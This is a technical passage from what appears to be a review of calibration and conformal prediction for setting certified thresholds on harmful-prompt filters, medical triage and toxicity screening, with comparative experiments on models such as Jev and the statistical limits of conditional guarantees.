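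Smaller sets are not necessarily better, given what Dabah and Tirer found about the classes. No general rule determines which changes to the scores will shrink them, either. In *Calibration Count Reuse*, Chopra (2026) constructs two populations such that the same valid adjustment shrinks the average set in one and enlarges it in the other, without changing how often the sets contain the true label.

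### One score for many cost ratios

Calibrated probabilities help most when a filter needs more than one threshold. Suppose a school service and a security research firm use the same filter. The school considers allowing a harmful prompt 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and the firm considers it only 4 times as bad. If the scores are calibrated, the school can set its threshold at 0.01 and the firm at 0.2 without any labelled prompts. The threshold can also vary by prompt. A prompt to a model that can run code might need a lower threshold than the same prompt to a model that can only chat.

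Uddin and colleagues ran their procedure separately for each tolerance and budget, so each certificate covers only one such setting. They point out that an operator who wants to choose the tolerance after seeing the held-out data needs another sample or a test designed for that choice.

Meeting a budget on an error rate also doesn't ensure that each decision reflects how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a certified threshold allows 900 prompts of which 1% are harmful and another 100, scored just below the cut-off, of which 40% are harmful. The false omission rate is 4.9%, within a budget of 5%. But an operator who considers allowing a harmful prompt 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should block those last 100. Under the two-action loss, the expected loss is 38 from allowing them and 3 from blocking them. Calibrated scores of 0.01 and 0.40 for the two groups would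 show the operator this difference, but the certificate covers only the average error rate across all allowed prompts.

How much an operator can rely on this depends on the cost ratio as well as the calibration. An ECE of 0.06, like that of the recalibrated gates, gives a useful bound on regret for an operator who considers both mistakes equally bad, but a worthless one for an operator who considers one mistake 19 times as bad as the other. The second operator has more reason to test a threshold on labelled prompts.

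## Experiments comparing thresholds taken from scores with certified thresholds

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities over fixed options instead of text. Almeida (2026) writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that every answer comes with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". The *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation describes these as distributions that code can branch on. A developer with a 5% budget who takes both statements at face value would set the threshold at 0.05. Messoudi and Mansar measured how well such thresholds work for Jev and eight other models.

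### The vendor's claim and the measurements

Almeida's post also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes ranking, not calibration. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page about the company, states the training goal using the usual meaning of calibration, that answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. It adds that developers can test Jev on their own data to set thresholds for human review.

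Messoudi and Mansar obtained these results for Jev. In the two document tasks, the system discards documents that score below the threshold, so the false omission rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

| Data set | What the score should detect | ECE | AUC | False omission rate at τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Harmful prompts | 0.034 | 0.963 | 3.3% |
| ATBench | Unsafe behaviour in agents' logs | 0.076 | 0.768 | 33.3% |
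| StackOverflow | Relevant documents | 0.099 | 0.790 | 8.1% |
| Aegis | Harmful prompts | 0.183 | 0.936 | 20.8% |
| S-Labs | Prompt injections | 0.185 | 0.947 | 11.2% |
| SciDocs | Relevant documents | 0.290 | 0.917 | 22.8% |

A developer who had tested Jev only on WildGuardMix would have found the vendor's claim roughly true. But on SciDocs, the same threshold discarded 579 documents, including 132 relevant ones, about a quarter of all the relevant documents in the test. These counts, like several below, are calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes. The high figure for ATBench is much weaker evidence, because only six logs scored below 0.15, and two of them were unsafe.

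Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no vendor can promise calibration in general, because it depends on the customer's data as well as the model. Jev gives the same text the same score for every customer, even when their traffic differs. Suppose its scores are calibrated on a collection where 10% of documents are relevant, and a customer uses it on one where 50% are. If the distribution of scores is unchanged among relevant documents and among irrelevant ones, the odds of relevance at every score are nine times as high, so half of the documents scoring 0.1 are relevant.

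Half of the SciDocs pairs are relevant by construction, which may account for some of Jev's error there. It can't account for all of it, because the StackOverflow pairs are balanced in the same way and Jev's false omission rate on them stayed below the threshold at all six values tested.

Results from other tests of Jev also conflict. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's probabilities for choices between options are well calibrated, based on 346,009 requests across 37 data sets. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, objects that outside benchmarks check only the model's confidence in its answer, not the probability of every option. Porcedda compared Jev's probabilities with known true distributions and concluded that Jev behaves as if it were suppressing a third answer, "I don't know". Allowing for that answer raised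 the median score for choices from 0.771 to 0.978 out of 1. The tests used different data and different kinds of question, so both results can be right, and neither helps an operator much in predicting how a threshold would perform on other inputs.

### Three ways to choose a threshold

Messoudi and Mansar tested 47 combinations of model and data set, since not every model suits every task. They tried six budgets on each, for a total of 282 settings. The held-out samples had 250 to 1,051 labelled inputs, and the test sets were about as large.

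One rule sets τ = α and uses no labels. Another takes the thresholds whose observed false omission rate in the held-out sample is within the budget and picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. The last rule certifies a threshold with Learn then Test at δ = 10%. The table shows how often the false omission rate on the test set exceeded the budget, among the settings where the rule produced a measurable rate.

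| Budget | τ = α | Best observed | Certified | Settings without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 19 of 23 | 0 of 10 | 37 of 47 |
| 10% | 22 of 38 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 27 of 47 |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 20 of 32 | 1 of 24 | 23 of 47 |
| 20% | 20 of 43 | 19 of 34 | 3 of 29 | 18 of 47 |
| 40% | 13 of 47 | 20 of 44 | 4 of 34 | 13 of 47 |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 12 of 46 | 3 of 36 | 11 of 47 |
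| All | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 108 of 209 (51.7%) | 12 of 153 (7.8%) | 129 of 282 (45.7%) |

Choosing the best observed threshold went over the budget more often than trusting the scores and setting τ = α, but by much less. The mean excess, counting settings within the budget as zero, was 7.1 percentage points for τ = α, 1.2 for the best observed threshold and 0.1 for the certified one. Among settings that went over, the means were about 17, 2.3 and 1.2 points. Using labels to choose the best observed threshold keeps its error close to the budget, while nothing limits the error with τ = α.

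The largest excess over the budget was 73 points, for the model Span-01 on Aegis, where its AUC of 0.565 is close to chance. At a budget of 5%, its false omission rate was 78.3%, since 18 of the 23 prompts it allowed were harmful. At a budget of 15%, its excess fell to 46 points, but it allowed 283 of the 388 harmful prompts in the test. Ranking by excess alone would therefore rate the filter with the 5% budget as worse, although it let through far fewer harmful prompts.

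Qwen3Guard ranked the prompts in S-Labs almost perfectly, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a threshold of 0.15 allowed about 480 of the 525 attacks along with every harmless prompt. The certified threshold for the same budget allowed 76 attacks and 93% of the harmless prompts.

Fine-tuning the small open model Kev worsened its calibration on StackOverflow but allowed it to be certified at more budgets. The fine-tuning used about 10,000 examples and took 37 minutes on one graphics card. It raised ECE from 0.051 to 0.160 and AUC from 0.599 to 0.810. The original version received no certificate at any budget, while the fine-tuned version received one at every budget except 5% and could discard half of the irrelevant documents at 15%. Across all six data sets, fine-tuning raised the number of certified settings from 13 of 36 to 31 of 36.

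### When no threshold could be certified

Strict budgets, small samples and weak ranking account for many of the 129 failures, but the order of testing must account for others. Solar-Decide received no certificate in any of its 36 settings, although its AUC on WildGuardMix was 0.893. Only 44% of the WildGuardMix prompts are harmful, so even a filter that allows everything would meet a 50% budget. The threshold 0.5 gave an observed rate of 19%, well below that budget.

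Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, so the lowest eligible threshold must have failed. Harmful prompts were presumably common among the few prompts with the lowest scores. An operator who expects this can fix two starting points in advance and assign δ/2 to each, so that a failure at the lowest threshold doesn't end the search.

The failures also affect the comparison between the rules. At the 15% budget, certification returned a threshold for 24 pairs. Setting τ = α allowed something in 23 of those pairs and exceeded the budget in 7. In the pairs without a certificate, it exceeded the budget in 16 of 18. Much of the gap between 42.0% and 7.8% therefore comes from certification returning no threshold in the hard cases. This is useful, since an operator most needs to block everything in those cases. Certification's advantage over the best observed threshold is clearer within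 the 24 certified pairs, where the best observed threshold exceeded the budget 16 times and the certified threshold once.

### How to read an exceedance rate

The 7.8% exceedance rate is 12 out of the 153 settings with a certificate. But δ bounds the chance of issuing a wrong certificate, as the previous section explained, so it should be compared with 12 out of 282, or 4.3%. The failure rate of τ = α also depends on which budgets are included. It was 56% of measurable settings at budgets of 20% or less, and 42% when looser budgets were included.

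Sampling noise in the test set makes each individual result uncertain. On StackOverflow at the 15% budget, Jev's certified threshold discarded 265 documents, of which 44 (16.6%) were relevant. If the true rate were 14%, the measured rate would still exceed 15% in about a third of tests this size. In all 12 settings where a certified threshold's measured rate exceeded the budget, the 95% interval for that rate includes the budget, so none of them is clear evidence of a bad threshold.

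An error rate of zero can be just as uninformative. At τ = 0.05, Span-01 discarded five SciDocs documents, none of them relevant. Even if one in five such documents were relevant, a sample of five would contain none about a third of the time. The published interval for this rate runs from 0% to 0%, because resampling five correct decisions cannot produce an error. Messoudi and Mansar warn readers about this.

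A larger limitation is that the experiment divided each data set only once. All models on a data set share the same held-out and test inputs, so one unlucky division affects them all. Eight of the 12 certified thresholds that exceeded the budget were on Aegis. At the 15% budget, the best observed threshold exceeded the budget for all five models that had one on Aegis, and for none of the six on S-Labs. The 282 settings are therefore far from independent trials. The published intervals don't capture the effect of the division, because they were computed by resampling the test inputs with the threshold fixed. Checking δ requires many draws of the held-out sample.

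### Repeated trials with sounds and images

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, repeated the draw 50 or 100 times per setting. Their systems detect machine faults from sound or detect AI-generated images. They accept an input when its risk score is low enough and otherwise abstain, for example by leaving the machine to a human inspector. The budget limits the error rate among accepted inputs, which corresponds to the filter's false omission rate. Zhou and Wang's "naive" rule picks the highest threshold whose observed error rate is within the budget, unlike the other paper's "naive" rule, which sets τ = α.

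In the synthetic trials, the scores of safe and unsafe inputs followed two overlapping bell curves, with an AUC of about 0.86. Each trial used 200 held-out inputs and 5,000 test inputs, so test noise was much smaller than in the experiments above. The uncorrected threshold exceeded a 5% budget in 49% of trials when 10% of inputs were unsafe, in 73% when 30% were, and in 70% when half were.

Zhou and Wang compared this rule with three upper bounds on the error rate, all at δ = 10%. Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial bound, which they call Clopper–Pearson after its inventors, appeared earlier. The third, WSR, named after Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, treats the evidence as a series of bets:

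1. To test whether the true error rate could be R, start with a stake of 1 and bet that each accepted input is safe. The size of the bet, ν, lies between 0 and 1, and one fixes it before seeing the label.
2. A safe input multiplies the stake by 1 + νR, and an unsafe one by 1 − ν(1 − R).
3. If the true error rate is R or higher, the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 2,000 is then at most 1 in 2,000.
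4. If the stake passes 2,000, rule out R. The upper bound is the lowest rate ruled out in this way.

The figure is 2,000 because the study divides δ among 200 candidate thresholds. To rule out an error rate of 10%, WSR needs at least 80 safe inputs in a row, compared with 73 for Clopper–Pearson and 380 for Hoeffding. A sample of 200 is therefore too small for Hoeffding at that budget, even with a perfect detector. The table shows the average share of inputs that each method accepted.

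| Unsafe inputs | Budget | Hoeffding | WSR | Clopper–Pearson | Uncorrected | Trials over budget, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 49.4% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 76.2% | 96.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 43.6% | 48.1% | 83.1% | 59% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 45.4% | 54% |

Of the three bounds, Clopper–Pearson accepted the most inputs, as expected for binary errors. WSR accepted nearly as many, and it also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a polyp that a model misses. At a budget of 5%, all three accepted less than 1% of inputs.

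No certified threshold exceeded its budget in the synthetic trials. Across all the randomly split data, real and synthetic, certified thresholds exceeded their budgets in 4 of 6,600 runs, although δ would allow up to 10%. The rate is this low partly because dividing δ by 200 is overly conservative. It means that certifying a 5% budget requires 149 accepted inputs without an error, while fixed-sequence testing requires only 45. Runs that accepted nothing also count as safe here, whereas Messoudi and Mansar excluded them.

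On real data, the uncorrected threshold exceeded its budget in 34% to 52% of random splits for images and in 20% to 68% for machine sounds. The image detector had an AUC of 0.835. At a 20% budget, thresholds certified with the Clopper–Pearson bound accepted 10.3% of the images, those certified with WSR accepted 3.7%, and those certified with Hoeffding accepted none. The sound detectors, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.65, were too weak for any bound to certify much at that budget. The uncorrected rule still returned thresholds for them, and with one detector it accepted only 3.3% of the recordings on average but exceeded the 20% budget in 68% of splits.

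### Machine types and image generators missing from the sample

A deployed detector may receive data from a type of machine or an image generator that was absent from the held-out sample. Zhou and Wang simulated this by choosing thresholds on some groups and testing them on others. They compared the results with those from random splits of the same data, which separates the effect of new groups from any fault in the method or code. These are the shares of runs in which Clopper–Pearson thresholds exceeded the budget.

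| Data | Budget | Random division | New groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic groups | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Synthetic groups | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Image generators | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Image generators | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| Machine types, three of four detectors | 40% | 0–2% | 18–26% |

The study's abstract gives a range of 9% to 30% for unseen machine types and generators, but that range comes from the synthetic groups. For unseen generators, the rate stayed below the 10% that δ allows.

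That average is a poor guide for an operator, because the outcome depended almost entirely on which generators were new. In 100 further runs at the 20% budget, the threshold never failed when the test included at most one of the three generators that were hardest to detect. It failed in 21% of the runs with two of them and in every run with all three. Only one in 35 ways of choosing three generators out of seven includes all three, so such runs barely affect the average, but an operator whose users favour those generators would face them every day. Among the machines, almost all the failures occurred in tests on valves. With one sound detector, thresholds at the 40% budget failed in 63% of the runs that tested on valves and in none of the others.

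Zhou and Wang tried a more cautious rule, which certifies a threshold separately for each group in the held-out sample and uses the lowest. On the synthetic groups at a 10% budget, this cut failures from 27% to 1%, but the share of inputs accepted fell from 62% to 2%. Acceptance fell because each group has fewer labels than the whole sample and the hardest group sets the threshold for all of them. The rule still gives no guarantee for a group that the operator has never sampled.

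## Which errors a certificate covers and which it leaves out

A certified system can make dangerous errors even when its inputs come from the same source as the held-out sample and its guarantee holds exactly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and a system labels every patient "healthy". The label is right for 980 patients, so the system's overall coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, is 98%. A certificate for 98% coverage would be valid, although the system misses all 20 dangerous cases.

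Suppose also that all 20 dangerous cases come from a clinic that sent 50 of the 1,000 patients. The same 20 mistakes then give an error rate of 2% across all patients but 40% among that clinic's patients.

| Error rate | In the example | Procedure that can bound it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error: patients whose set omits the true label | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | Split conformal prediction |
| Miss rate: dangerous cases released | 20 of 20 (100%) | Conformal risk control or risk-controlling prediction sets, applied to dangerous cases |
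| False omission rate: released patients who are dangerous cases | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | Learn then Test |
| Error within the clinic | 20 of 50 (40%) | Any of these procedures, applied to the clinic's patients alone |

A limit on the overall error is only a weak guarantee for rare cases. If dangerous cases make up a share π of all cases and the overall error is at most α, all the errors could fall on dangerous cases, so the system may miss up to α/π of them. To be sure of catching at least 90% of a condition that affects 2% of patients, the operator would need an overall error of at most 0.2%.

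### An audit of lung cancer triage

Li, Liu and colleagues examined what this could mean for patients with lung cancer in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (May 2026). They used two models that predict whether a patient will die within 24 months, one based on clinical data and the other on features of scans. The training data came from 420 patients, about 60% of whom died within that time. They applied the models to a second collection of 123 patients, of whom 28 (22.8%) died within 24 months.

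The triage rule releases a patient without review if the prediction set contains only "no event". It flags the patient for urgent attention if the set contains only "event", and sends the patient to ordinary review if the set contains both labels or neither. The researchers randomly divided the 123 patients 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to adjust the scores to the lower death rate, 31 to set the conformal cut-off for 90% coverage, and the other 61 to count the decisions the rule would have made. The adjustment added one constant to the log-odds of every score, so it did not change their order.

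| Model | Cut-off | Patients reviewed | Event patients released | Events among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | One for all patients, before adjustment | 100% | 0% | None released |
| Clinical | One for all patients, after adjustment | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Clinical | One for each label | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Scans | One for all patients, after adjustment | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
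| Scans | One for each label | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

With the clinical model and a single cut-off, the adjustment more than halved the reviewing work and lowered overall coverage only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the rule would have released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The guarantee allows up to 44% (0.10/0.228). In one in twenty divisions, the rule would have released at least 77% of these patients. The divisions all reuse the same 123 patients, so these figures show how much the result depends on the division, not how the rule would perform in another hospital.

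An order-preserving change to the scores does not alter a certificate for the false omission rate, but in an invented example with 100 held-out patients, it changed who was released.

| Original score | Adjusted score | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 20 | 14 |

Split conformal prediction measures disagreement as S for survivors and 1 − S for patients who died, and for 90% coverage it uses the 91st smallest value as the cut-off. With the original scores, the cut-off is 0.5. The 80 lower-scoring patients get both labels and the other 20 get only "event", so everyone goes to review. With the adjusted scores, the cut-off is 0.71, so a set includes "event" only if the score is at least 0.29. The 80 lower-scoring patients fall below that, so the system releases them all, including 9 of the 23 who died, while overall coverage is still 91%. The adjustment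 keeps the patients in the same order, but it changes their sets because the same cut-off applies to both S and 1 − S, which the adjustment moves in opposite directions.

### A separate cut-off for each label

Class-conditional calibration computes one cut-off from held-out patients with the event and another from those without it. On average, at most 10% of event patients then get a prediction set that omits "event". Adjusting the probabilities without changing their order doesn't affect this rule, because each cut-off depends only on the order within one label.

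A conformal cut-off for 90% coverage needs at least nine examples, so the held-out sample must include at least nine event patients. A sample of 31 patients from this collection contains seven event patients on average, and fewer than nine about 77% of the time. When there are fewer than nine, every prediction set includes "event" and no patient is released.

This shortage of labels explains only part of the heavy reviewing, although it is the reason Li and colleagues give. When they set the cut-offs on 61 patients, the chance of having fewer than nine events fell to 1%, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to review. With 9 to 18 held-out event patients, the rule cannot release any of them, which is stricter than a 10% limit requires. The models also ranked patients poorly, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.62, and more labels for setting the cut-offs wouldn't improve the ranking.

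No cut-off can cover a class that is missing from the held-out sample, and adding classes later can break the guarantee for the old ones. In *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026) certified a 10% limit on missed pixels for five models that assign each pixel of an image to one of 150 classes, then extended the list to 845. The miss rate for the original 150 classes rose to between 13.8% and 15.4% in four of the five models, because the score of each class depended on which others were on the list. Scoring every class against a fixed reference list restored the guarantee for the original classes. An operator who adds a category of harm to a filter should check for the same effect.

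### How often a system commits, and how often it is then wrong

Overall coverage doesn't determine how often a system gives a definite answer. Suppose a system gives 700 of 1,000 inputs a single label, which is right 95% of the time, and defers the other 300 to a person. Coverage is 96.5% if the prediction sets for those 300 contain both labels and 66.5% if they are empty, even though the system takes the same actions in both cases.

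*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, February 2026) therefore proposes measuring the rates of commitment, deferral and error directly. The method sets the cut-offs on one labelled sample and counts outcomes on a second, the audit sample. The second sample is needed because the cut-offs depend on the first, so error counts from the first don't follow the usual binomial distribution.

One test used Tox21, a benchmark with twelve kinds of toxicity. For one of them, SR-MMP, Zwart set separate cut-offs for toxic and non-toxic compounds, with a target of 90% coverage for each. The published rates correspond to these numbers for every 1,000 compounds.

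| | Set contains only "toxic" | Set contains only "non-toxic" | Set contains both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic compounds | 106 | 11 | 31 |
| Non-toxic compounds | 70 | 581 | 201 |

The overall error is 8.1% and the miss rate for toxic compounds is 7.4%, both within the 10% target. The system gives a definite verdict on 768 compounds, and 10.5% of those verdicts are wrong. The error rate is 1.9% for "non-toxic" verdicts but 40% for "toxic" ones. Toxic compounds are rare, so mislabeling even a modest share of the non-toxic compounds makes a large fraction of the "toxic" verdicts wrong.

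Stronger guarantees also lead to fewer decisions. Across all twelve kinds of toxicity, the standard method gave a single label to 52% of compounds, but its coverage fell below 90% in 30.5% of the tests. Zwart's correction, which is designed to reach 90% coverage with high probability instead of on average, reduced these shortfalls to 6.8% of tests but gave a single label to only 40% of compounds.

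### Selecting inputs by their prediction sets

Anyone who acts only on the "toxic" verdicts is selecting inputs by their prediction sets, and the guarantee for all inputs may not hold for the selected ones. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) demonstrates this on a dataset of molecules, 3% of which were active against HIV. When every molecule whose prediction set contained only "active" was selected, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were still inactive at 99% coverage.

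Prediction sets for a two-label classifier can reach 90% coverage even if every single-label set is wrong, because a set with both labels always contains the true one. If 90 of 100 molecules get both labels and the other 10 get only "active", coverage is at least 90% even if all 10 are inactive. Class-conditional calibration doesn't prevent most "active" predictions from being wrong. With 97 inactive molecules and 3 active ones, a 10% error rate for inactive molecules allows nearly 10 false leads, against at most 3 true ones.

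One remedy is to compute the cut-off only from held-out cases that would also have been selected, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. If the rule selects every input with a score above a fixed value, these are the held-out cases above that value. A rule such as "take the ten highest scores in this batch" is harder to handle, because whether a case is selected depends on the others. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) swap each held-out case with the selected one and check whether the rule would then select the held-out case. They compute the cut-off from the cases that pass this check. The method works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the held-out data, and it guarantees coverage given that an input was selected.

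Jin and Candès instead make the selection itself the thing to control. Their method, conformal selection, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the selected cases. For a filter that receives prompts in batches of m and has n held-out prompts, a simple version works as follows:

1. For each new prompt, count the harmful held-out prompts with the same score or a lower one, add 1, and divide by n + 1. This is a p-value for the hypothesis that the prompt is harmful.
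2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest k for which the value in position k is at most αk/m.
3. Allow the k prompts with the smallest p-values.

The rule in the last two steps is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. With 999 held-out prompts, a batch of 200 and a budget of 5%, the filter can allow 160 prompts if the 160th-smallest p-value is at most 0.04, which means that at most 39 harmful held-out prompts score as low as that prompt. If about 4% of all traffic is harmful and scores that low, the batch will contain 8 such prompts on average, which is 5% of 160.

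*Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) notes that the guarantee needs only exchangeability between the held-out and new data. On the HIV data, the false discovery rate was almost exactly at the target, and the method found many more active molecules than a Bonferroni correction did.

Conformal selection limits the share of allowed prompts that are harmful only on average over batches, so a single batch can exceed the limit, and the method protects poorly when prompts arrive one at a time. Suppose 10% of prompts are harmful and the scores are noise. With batches of one, the filter allows a prompt if its p-value is at most 0.05, which happens about half the time. Of the allowed prompts, 10% are harmful, twice the 5% budget. The guarantee still holds because a batch in which the filter allows nothing counts as having no errors, which brings the average over all batches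 down to 5%. For a filter that has to answer each prompt as it arrives, a certified threshold on the false omission rate is the better choice.

### Why no procedure can guarantee each input

A patient would like a guarantee for their own case. The strictest version requires the prediction set to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every possible input, for every distribution of the data. Vladimir Vovk and, independently, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no useful procedure can achieve this from a finite sample when no single input has a positive probability of recurring. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result for numerical outcomes, where the prediction intervals must have infinite expected length. For a filter with α = 10%, the reasoning is as follows:

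1. Take a prompt that is plainly harmless, and imagine a second source of traffic that is identical except that all prompts in a tiny region around this one are harmful.
2. If the region is small enough, a held-out sample almost certainly contains no prompts from it, so samples from the two sources look the same.
3. The guarantee must hold for the second source, so the procedure must include "harmful" in the set for this prompt at least 90% of the time. It can't tell the sources apart, so it must do the same for the first.

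The argument applies to almost every prompt, so a filter that allows a prompt only if its prediction set excludes "harmful" could allow at most 10% of traffic, even with a perfect classifier.

All the conditions matter. If the inputs are answers to three yes-or-no questions, only eight inputs are possible, and an operator can count outcomes for each. If the operator assumes that risk changes smoothly between similar inputs, nearby cases provide evidence, and the guarantee can hold approximately in large samples. With that assumption, however, it is no longer distribution-free. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at each input.

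Writers sometimes overlook this limit when they describe conformal prediction. Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* for presenting it as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". The prediction set depends on the individual patient's data, but the 90% coverage rate is an average over patients.

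Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold within every group that makes up at least a given share of the population. A simple but conservative way to keep the error at or below 5% in every group with at least 10% of patients is to limit the overall error to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. The researchers proved that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee must hold for every conceivable group of that size.

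### Guarantees for chosen groups

The operator can get useful guarantees by naming the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the operator can certify a threshold for each one. In the earlier example of grouping loss, prompts with a score of 0.03 were harmful 21% of the time in a rare language and 1% elsewhere. Under a 5% budget, a separate certificate for the rare language would stop the filter from allowing the rare-language prompts with that score.

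Certifying each group separately requires more labels. To certify 20 groups with a 10% chance of any failure, the operator could give each a failure probability of 0.5%. With a 5% budget, this raises the minimum number of allowed prompts from 45 for a single certificate to 104 per group, or 2,080 in all.

A prompt can belong to several overlapping groups, such as one for its language and one for its customer. Barber and colleagues compute a cut-off for each group and give every input the most cautious one among its groups. They show that the resulting intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with the number of held-out cases in the smallest group. If the collection is too rich, the impossibility result applies again. For example, an operator might represent each prompt as a list of numbers and want a guarantee for every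 set of prompts within some distance of a central one. With 1,000 labelled prompts and lists of at least 2,001 numbers, no method that relies only on exchangeability can do essentially better than tightening the overall limit.

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a more flexible approach. The operator chooses a class of functions that give more weight to some inputs than others, and the method adjusts the cut-off for each input so that coverage holds under all these weightings. A function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives a guarantee for that group, and the groups may overlap. Hullman describes this as the approach with the fewest assumptions but points out that somebody still has to choose the functions.

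Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. A multicalibrated classifier is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, including overlapping ones. The algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the observed frequency differs noticeably from the score, corrects the score for those inputs, and repeats until it finds none. In the language example, it would replace the shared score of 0.03 with 0.21 for the rare language and 0.01 for the others. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would then have a false omission rate below 5% in every group. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, consider the method impractical for more than a few labels because it needs too much data.

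### Prediction sets as a basis for decisions

Even a guarantee for the right group does not determine how to act on a prediction set. But a risk-neutral decision maker, one who cares about average results, can act on calibrated probabilities as if they were true.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) argues that prediction sets serve the same purpose for risk-averse people. Such a person wants an action and a level of benefit that it will reach with probability at least 1 − α, and wants that level to be as high as possible on average. This level is known in finance as value at risk. Someone who knows only that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α should choose the action whose worst outcome across the labels in the set is best. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule has a better guarantee when α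 is below one half.

They also prove that applying the worst-case rule to a prediction set designed for the decision can achieve the best value at risk possible, even for someone who knows the full distribution of the data. They turn this result into an algorithm that works with any existing model and has a distribution-free guarantee. In their experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendations, the algorithm gave higher benefits at each level of safety than several other conformal methods.

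The result depends on whether value at risk is what the operator cares about. Suppose allowing a harmless prompt has a value of 100, blocking any prompt 98, and allowing a harmful one 0. If a prompt has a 5% chance of being harmful, allowing it is worth 95 on average, so a risk-neutral operator blocks it. At α = 10%, value at risk doesn't count an outcome with a 5% chance, however bad it is, so the supposedly risk-averse operator who uses it allows the prompt.

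The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If 2% of prompts are harmful and α is 2%, the best policy by this measure is to allow everything, since the benefit is then 100 with 98% probability. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to guarantees within chosen groups of inputs. But these groups are defined by what the system can observe, so an operator who needs a limit on missed harmful prompts has to impose it separately.

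Hullman and colleagues make a different objection, that a prediction set doesn't show which of its labels are more likely. Suppose three diagnoses, A, B and C, have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a set with 95% coverage contains only B and C. A doctor who keeps the prior odds between B and C would put B at 63% and C at 32%. One who treats all labels in the set alike would put each at 50%. A third might reach another answer by recalling how often each diagnosis was right when this set appeared before. The doctors could choose different treatments, and the coverage guarantee doesn't show who is right. Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way for a risk-neutral person to use a set.

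Hullman and colleagues still see uses for prediction sets. A short list can save time when there are a thousand possible labels, and clinicians in one study said they would use the sets to rule critical conditions in or out. But the measured benefits are small. In an experiment that Hullman and colleagues cite, prediction sets helped most with unfamiliar images, and even there their users' accuracy differed by only 4 percentage points from that of people who saw a list of the model's top guesses with scores. Neither prediction sets nor calibrated probabilities account for information that an expert may have and the model lacks, such as how a patient looked in the examination room.

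Part of this dispute disappears if the operator counts outcomes for each set, as Zwart's audit does. In the toxicity example, a set containing only "toxic" was right 60% of the time, and one containing only "non-toxic" was right 98% of the time. These frequencies are in effect calibrated scores that take only a few values, like those from histogram binning, and a risk-neutral person can act on them. Zwart uses them to check whether acting on a single label makes sense. A company that loses much more by discarding a safe compound than by sending it for another test should not discard everything the system labels "toxic", even though each label's coverage guarantee is valid.

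## Changed data and repeated decisions

Calibrated scores, certified thresholds and frequencies counted on a held-out sample all describe the traffic that the sample came from. Later, the mix of prompts may change while the risk of each prompt stays the same, or the share of harmful prompts may rise while harmful and harmless prompts each look as they did before. The operator may also change what counts as harmful. How much the operator can repair without new labels depends on which of these changes has occurred.

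### A different mix of inputs

In the earlier example of a rare language, a tenth of the prompts with a score of 0.03 were in that language. Of those, 21% were harmful, compared with 1% of the rest, so 3% were harmful overall and the score was calibrated. If a new customer raises the language's share to half, 11% of the prompts with this score are harmful and the score is no longer calibrated, although no prompt has become riskier. A threshold of 0.05 that was validly certified for a 5% budget may now exceed that budget. Only a score equal to each prompt's true risk would stay calibrated under every such change.

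Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) how to correct for a change in the inputs that leaves the risk of each input the same:

1. Give each held-out prompt a weight, which is its frequency in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old.
2. Weight the new prompt in the same way, and count its disagreement as the largest possible.
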